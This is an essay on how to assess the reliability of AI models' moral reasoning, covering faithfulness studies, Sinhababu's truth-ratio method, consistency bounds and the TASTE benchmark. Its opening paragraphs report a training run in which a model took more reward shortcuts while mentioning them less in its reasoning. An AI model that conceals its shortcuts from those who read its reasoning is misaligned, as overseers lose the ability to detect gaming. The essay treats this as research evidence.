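Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), estimates this effect using an existing small run in which training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for shortcuts, or ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The model's use of words connected with shortcuts fell by 61 percent during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

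In a comparable run where the model was scored without access to its reasoning, it kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small, involved tasks rather than moral verdicts, and wasn't used for any Google product. But companies do tune models' moral answers, and if they rewarded reasoning for sounding humane, they could get more humane-sounding reasoning without changing what determined the verdicts.

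*MoReBench* (2025), a set of tests of moral reasoning, provides some direct evidence about whether a model's reasoning affects its moral verdicts. In one experiment, researchers used 30 dilemmas for which human experts had written arguments on both sides. They recorded what a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for either the same choice or the opposite one. The content of the inserted argument could materially affect the model's choice, and the researchers describe models' moral reasoning as "moderately faithful".

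The experiment shows that the reasoning a model is given affects its verdict, but it doesn't show that the model's own reasoning could have reached either verdict. A model that leans towards "wrong" from the start may write only arguments for "wrong", and those arguments may then lead it to that verdict. The arguments would still be a cause of the verdict, but the initial leaning would have determined which arguments the model wrote.

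*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared models that gave reasons before deciding whom to save with models that decided first. It measured how closely the kinds of reasons matched the models' tendency to save the larger group. The match was generally much stronger when the reasons came first. Explanations given after a decision may therefore mainly satisfy a reader's wish for an explanation. The researchers note that they can't establish causation, and a prior leaning could again explain both the reasons and the choice.

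Models may also have learned a style of moral argument that doesn't reflect how they decide. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) calls this "moral ventriloquism". It uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which end with a "post-conventional" stage where people appeal to general principles instead of rules or approval. It finds that models use post-conventional language uniformly, even when they invoke different principles, and suggests that this may be a surface effect of tuning. If so, a model's talk of the patient's autonomy might be better evidence of which answers raters liked than of why the model condemned the lie.

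A verdict can be justified even if it came before its argument. People often see at once that something is wrong and find the reason later, if at all. Railton thinks such intuitions can draw on a large body of experience that nobody could set out as a deduction. A model's immediate reaction to the doctor's lie might likewise depend on the fact that the lie takes a decision away from the patient. In that case, the model's ability to respond to the right features would justify the verdict, and the evidence for that ability has to come from its responses to many cases. The validity of an argument it composed afterwards would add nothing to the verdict's justification.

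The fact that a model has produced a plausible argument for its verdict is weak evidence for that verdict if the model could have argued equally well for the other side, as GPT-4o did for Landes and colleagues. A reader can still check the argument's premises herself.

Checking a model's moral reasoning is also difficult. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read models' reasoning about moral questions, some of which contained deliberate errors. They were worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented facts, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error. Suppose the patient had told her doctor that she didn't want to hear the diagnosis, and the model's argument left this out. A reader who already disapproved of the lie might well not notice.

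## Checking moral reliability without an answer key

A person can check how often a calculator is right without knowing how it works. She picks sums at random, works out the answers in some other way and compares. If the calculator gets 1,000 random sums right, she can be about 95 percent confident that it makes mistakes less than 0.3 percent of the time, because a calculator with a higher error rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting them all right.

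Testing a model's moral reliability by scoring its answers requires a list of correct moral verdicts. Suppose a hospital asks a model 50 questions about what to tell patients, and the model recommends candour every time. The model might score 100 percent if the hospital marks its answers by the AMA's code, but 0 if it uses the rule that most Chicago doctors followed in 1961. To choose between these standards, the hospital has to settle the moral question it wanted help with.

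The hospital could test the model only on verdicts that almost nobody disputes, such as that burning babies for fun is wrong. This is worth doing, because a model that failed would be dangerous. But the Chicago doctors would have passed this test too. A perfect score on easy questions is evidence of accuracy on hard ones only if accuracy carries over.

### From non-moral beliefs to moral ones

Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, argues that we can estimate the accuracy of moral beliefs without assuming that any particular moral belief is true. He uses the *truth ratio* of a process, which is the proportion of true beliefs among those it produces. His method has three stages:

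1. Sort beliefs by the psychological processes that produce them.
2. Estimate each process's truth ratio, either from the non-moral beliefs it produces or from contradictions among its moral beliefs.
3. Adjust confidence in each moral belief in light of the truth ratio of the process behind it.

The first stage faces the generality problem, since we can describe any process in many ways. Sinhababu groups beliefs by their causal mechanism and treats conditions such as brightness and distance as *parameters* that affect how well the mechanism works. If people can recognise frogs at 20 metres in daylight but not by moonlight, we can predict that they will do no better on a moonless night. Subject matter isn't a parameter in its own right. Eyesight is bad at detecting most bacteria because they are small, but it does better with one giant species that can reach 0.75 millimetres.

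One of his examples concerns large numbers. When people mark one million on a line that runs from one thousand to one billion, they often put it halfway, although it belongs about 0.1% of the way from the left end. Moral judgements about large harms seem to go wrong in a similar way. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. The median offer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

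Sinhababu suggests that a single process, which handles large numbers badly, produces both results. We can see it fail on the number line, where we know the right answer, so we should also distrust it about seabirds, where we don't. We can draw this conclusion without knowing how much a seabird is worth, but only if the same process does produce both results, which Sinhababu says needs more evidence. Perhaps people offered about $80 because that was what they could spare, and gave little thought to the number of birds.

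The method could also support a moral theory. Introspection is a reliable way to tell how bright a colour looks or how loud a sound seems. If introspection also leads us to believe that pleasure is good, that belief is probably true. If, in addition, emotional reactions produce all our other basic moral beliefs and lead different cultures to contradictory conclusions, we should give up those other beliefs. That leaves *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Sinhababu offers this as an illustration that others might test. The doubtful step is the claim that introspection detects goodness. I can notice that I am enjoying a song, but Moore would say that whether my enjoyment is good is a further question.

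### Whether accuracy carries over

One objection is that a process could be accurate about ordinary facts and hopeless about morality. Sinhababu replies with the case of Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after death in the hope that a future society will revive him. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love, but points out that it has never been wrong about frozen heads. Sinhababu also imagines a critic of Galileo who accepts that telescopes work on distant things on Earth but denies that this tells us anything about Jupiter's moons. Both are unreasonable to dismiss a method's record on other subjects. In 1676, Ole Rømer used a telescope to observe an eclipse of one of those moons and worked out the speed of light to within 30 percent, centuries before anyone could send a spacecraft to check what telescopes showed.

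The examples show that a new subject isn't enough to make a reliable process suspect. But there was also a reason to expect the telescope to work on Jupiter, because light reaches it from a moon in the same way as from a ship. If moral facts cause nothing, we have no such reason to trust moral beliefs. Sinhababu grants that if moral properties are abstract, the reliability of the senses may not carry over to them. A non-naturalist would have to start from a process that is already accurate about abstract things, as some do when they argue from mathematical intuition to moral intuition.

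Sinhababu also concedes that the method can mislead. According to two psychologists he cites, the process that lets us detect other people also produces belief in gods. If there are no gods, this process is wrong about them even though it is excellent at detecting people. He answers that anyone who bets against induction because it might fail will lose more often than she wins.

That is sensible general advice, but with a language model we have a specific reason to expect failure. Accuracy on checkable medical questions doesn't establish that a model's moral verdicts are reliable, even if the same training and the same network produced both. The anti-pain and pro-pain nursing programs have identical medical knowledge but reach opposite moral verdicts. Suppose each answers 95 percent of checkable medical questions correctly. If that justified 95 percent confidence in its moral verdicts, a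 hospital should be 95 percent confident that the nurse ought to give the drug and 95 percent confident that she ought to withhold it.

Sinhababu can reply that a programmer typed in the premise about pain, so it came from a different process than the medical knowledge did. This is true of the two programs, but a language model learns both medicine and ethics by predicting what people write. It is accurate about kidneys largely because the people who wrote about kidneys could check their claims. The model's truth ratio therefore depends partly on how accurate the writers are, and nobody knows how accurate they are about ethics.

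Even a known truth ratio wouldn't bring everyone to the same conclusion. Sinhababu describes an urn with 99 red marbles and one green one, in a room so dim that his colour vision is only 90 percent reliable. If the marble he draws looks green, the probability that it is green is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083.

Suppose a doctor in 1961 was 99 percent sure that silence was permissible, and a model he knew to be 90 percent reliable told him it was wrong. By the same calculation, he should have ended up only about 8 percent confident that silence was wrong. Someone who started at 50 percent should have ended up at 90. Sinhababu thinks people have little other evidence for basic moral claims, so the truth ratio should usually count for a lot. He would want to know how reliable the process behind the doctor's initial confidence was.

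### What contradictions prove

Contradictions are evidence of error whether or not accuracy carries over from other questions. Suppose a tester writes 100 yes-or-no moral questions and words each in two ways that have the same correct answer. In 20 of the 100 pairs, the model answers yes to one wording and no to the other. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 of the model's 200 answers, or 10 percent, are wrong. The tester can know this without knowing which answers are the wrong ones.

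In general, if *c* is the share of contradictory pairs and *e* is the share of wrong answers, then

c/2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − c/2.

The error rate has an upper limit because every contradictory pair also contains a right answer. When *c* is 0.2, the model could be wrong anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of the time.

The tester might try to narrow this range by assuming that the model makes mistakes at random, with the same probability *e* for each answer. A pair is contradictory when exactly one of its answers is wrong, so c = 2e(1 − e). If *c* is 0.2, *e* is about 0.11 or 0.89. Even with this generous assumption, she can't tell whether the model is usually right or usually wrong.

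She can't work out a model's error rate from these contradictions, however she counts them. For any model, we can imagine another that gives the opposite answer to every question. The two contradict themselves in the same pairs, but each is right wherever the other is wrong. If a model never contradicts itself, *c* is 0, but its error rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Removing contradictions can even make a model less accurate. Suppose all 160 answers in the consistent pairs are true, so the model is wrong 10 percent of the time. Engineers then train it to give the same answer to both wordings of a question. Its error rate falls to 0 if it settles on the true answer in all 20 contradictory pairs, but rises to 20 percent if it settles on the false answer each time. The tester would see the same improvement in consistency either way.

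The bound holds only if both wordings ask the same question, which is hard to guarantee in experiments on models' consistency. If there are more than two possible answers, both answers in a contradictory pair may be wrong, so the minimum error rate still holds but the maximum doesn't.

Sinhababu applies the same idea to contradictions between people. If one process leads some people to believe that genocide is permissible and others to believe that it isn't, the process produces many false beliefs, whoever is right. He thinks we should then distrust the process even where it causes no disagreement. If a Christian believes in the virgin birth because of the same process that gives Hindus beliefs she rejects, she has a reason to doubt the virgin birth, even if Hinduism never explicitly denies it.

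By this reasoning, if a model contradicts itself about dying patients, we also have some reason to doubt its consistent answers, though how much depends on the parameters. Contradictions about borderline cases may be only weak evidence of unreliability in clear ones, just as poor eyesight by moonlight is weak evidence of poor eyesight at noon.

### Choosing a system by its record elsewhere

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog reports a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to choose an AI adviser on uncheckable questions by its success on checkable ones. Engineers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One system might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases and another on intuitions about broad principles. Some might give more weight to simplicity and others to matching the data. The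 engineers would see which system did best in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask it the moral questions.

This resembles Sinhababu's method but has a practical advantage. Psychologists have to work out which processes produce human moral beliefs, while engineers could give two systems the same training text and vary only how they reason. A difference in their forecasting records would then be good evidence about the two ways of reasoning.

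Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about ethics. In checkable subjects, it may mostly work to favor simple theories that fit the data. Suppose a system with a strong preference for simplicity beats its rivals at physics and then recommends hedonism, because one basic value is simpler than five. Its success is evidence that simple theories tend to be true in physics, but the truth about ethics may be more complicated.

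He also accepts that a system may need the right moral intuitions to start with. The two nursing programs could have the same epistemic constitution and tie for first in every checkable subject. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that the techniques for training superintelligence would also improve intuitions, for instance by removing the human tendency to neglect scale. Removing it might help with the seabirds, but the two programs already agree about how much pain there is. He puts the chance that AI could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 percent. If Shulman's plan can't discover them, he finds it hard to see how anyone could be confident that another plan had.

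### When systems agree

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests checking whether different systems agree. If several of them were getting at the truth, we would expect them to reach the same conclusions, so we could trust them on the questions where they agree.

How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose five systems each have a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and a reader who starts at 50 percent learns that all five call the doctor's lie wrong. If their errors are independent, her confidence should be

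0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.88.

But if all five took their answer from the same textbook, and the textbook has a 60 percent chance of being right, her confidence should be only 60 percent, because the other four answers just repeat the first.

Real language models are probably somewhere in between. Companies train them on much of the same writing, and some also train them on other models' outputs. Bentham's Bulldog notes that AI systems will probably pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and that current models agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. He mentions this as a reason to hope that a system without feelings could still judge pain correctly. But if models learn these intuitions from shared training data, we would expect them to agree about pain whether or not they could discover moral truths.

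Researchers could use questions with checkable answers to estimate how independent two models are. If each model is wrong on 10 percent of the questions and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on only about 1 percent. If both are wrong on the same 8 percent, their agreement adds little to the evidence from one model alone. That would be a reason for caution about their agreement on moral questions, though two models could share more errors in ethics than in chemistry.

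Convergence would be stronger evidence of reliability if the systems all departed from their sources in the same direction. Suppose engineers train ten systems that reason in different ways, using only text written up to 1960, and all ten conclude that doctors should tell dying patients the truth. They couldn't have copied this from the prevailing medical opinion, which opposed it. But they might have derived it from something else in the text, such as what people wrote about honesty or freedom, so their agreement wouldn't rule out a shared mistake.

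### A test with research proposals

Researchers can get some evidence about whether good judgement carries over to questions that are hard to check. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research in *TASTE*. There is often no quick way to tell whether such a proposal is good, so they used experienced researchers' opinions as their standard.

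An AI model wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For each pair, a model has to predict which proposal the researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. Someone who guessed at random on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of attempts, so even Fable 5's result is only narrowly better than guessing. Its score also rose with the amount of reasoning it did, from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum.

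Models seem to do better when experiments can show whether their judgement was good. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses which contend that AI's ability to direct its own research now exceeds a human expert baseline. The benchmark *TasteVal* (2026) compares the "experimental research taste" of AI systems with that of human experts. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it, but warns that the model's score may involve some leakage and that the benchmark may mainly measure experimental design. If models can beat experts at experimental research and still judge safety proposals worse than experts do, someone who followed Shulman's plan couldn't assume that the best experimenter was also the best judge.

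The comparison is rough, because GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the models in *TASTE*, and those models may have scored low partly because they did not fully follow the instructions. Baig and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which they had been told not to focus on. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points.

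The human figure of 77 percent also needs some care. It applies to pairs chosen partly because one researcher had a strong opinion about them after talking to a colleague, whereas the models had no such discussions. Before talking, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

Other evidence suggests that research skills don't all improve together. In a test by Hall and Myers, the newest models could design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A *TASTE* researcher said in an online discussion that it is uncertain how far judgement about easily checked research will carry over to research that is hard to check. He thought models would probably be much stronger already if improvement on one hard-to-check benchmark carried over well to others.

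### How far research judgement resembles moral judgement

People can carry out a research proposal and may learn within a few years whether it was useful, but no experiment will settle whether a patient's right to decide matters more than sparing her despair. Research judgement also depends heavily on prediction. Baig and colleagues attributed 23 percent of the researchers' disagreements to different expectations about things like how well a technique would work in new situations, and another 17 percent to someone misreading the proposal. A model could be bad at predicting research outcomes and still be good at ethics, or the other way round.

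Some of the disagreements look more like moral ones. In 21 percent of cases, the researchers differed in how they weighted a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success, or in how they combined these into an overall preference. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer stand-in for ethics. It combines three benchmarks for the kinds of argument that philosophers use, in areas that lack practical feedback. But its main dataset relies on experts' ratings of arguments, so a high score shows that a model agrees with the experts.

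The same limit would apply to a moral version of *TASTE*. Suppose someone had built one in Chicago in 1961 by asking local doctors, as the experts, to compare pairs of possible replies to dying patients. The doctors would have agreed with one another most of the time, and discussion and a filter for strong confidence might have raised their agreement further. The model that most reliably recommended silence would have ranked first.

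A poor score on *TASTE* is more informative than a good one would be, because it gives us a reason to doubt that a model that does well on checkable questions is also a good judge of everything else. Even if a future model matches the researchers perfectly, we will still need some reason to think that experts in ethics are right.

### A system that vouches for itself

A hospital might be tempted to ask the model whether its moral verdicts are reliable. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they are. A reliable model would say yes 95 percent of the time, and an unreliable one would say yes 90 percent of the time, because it would judge its verdicts by the same mistaken premises that produced them. If the model says yes, the hospital's confidence should rise only to

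0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

Using a model's own assessment to show that its moral verdicts are reliable is like Roxanne checking her fuel gauge by reading it. Berker may be right that people can't vouch for their most basic faculties without relying on them, but that doesn't make a model's self-assessment evidence of its reliability.

Circular reasoning can also involve more steps, which makes it harder to notice. Bentham's Bulldog describes an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers grade AI systems, the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. He argues that people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so each generation might be able to identify a more competent successor. The graders would grade the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with its conclusions.

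If the graders ignore the conclusions, an articulate defender of silence could get top marks, since his reasoning may be excellent. If they mark him down for reaching the wrong answer, they are using their own moral beliefs as the answer key, and any mistake in those beliefs could pass from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation has an independent 95 percent chance of passing on sound standards, and nobody repairs mistakes. After ten generations, the chance that the standards are still sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, but the tenth generation would approve of its own standards whether or not they were sound.

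Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that people might need to be able to answer uncheckable questions before they can design a method for training a system to answer them reliably. Shulman's plan is an example, because someone has to decide that a good record in physics and forecasting qualifies a system to give moral advice, and if the winning system makes that decision, it is certifying itself.

Self-examination can still be useful when it could show that the system is wrong. A model can search its own answers for contradictions, and any it finds prove that it has made a mistake. But if the pro-pain program uses its own premise to audit its advice to nurses, it will approve every verdict. If the anti-pain program audits the same advice, it will reject every verdict that depends on whether pain is good. The hospital can tell from the two reports that at least one program is wrong about pain,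 but not which one.
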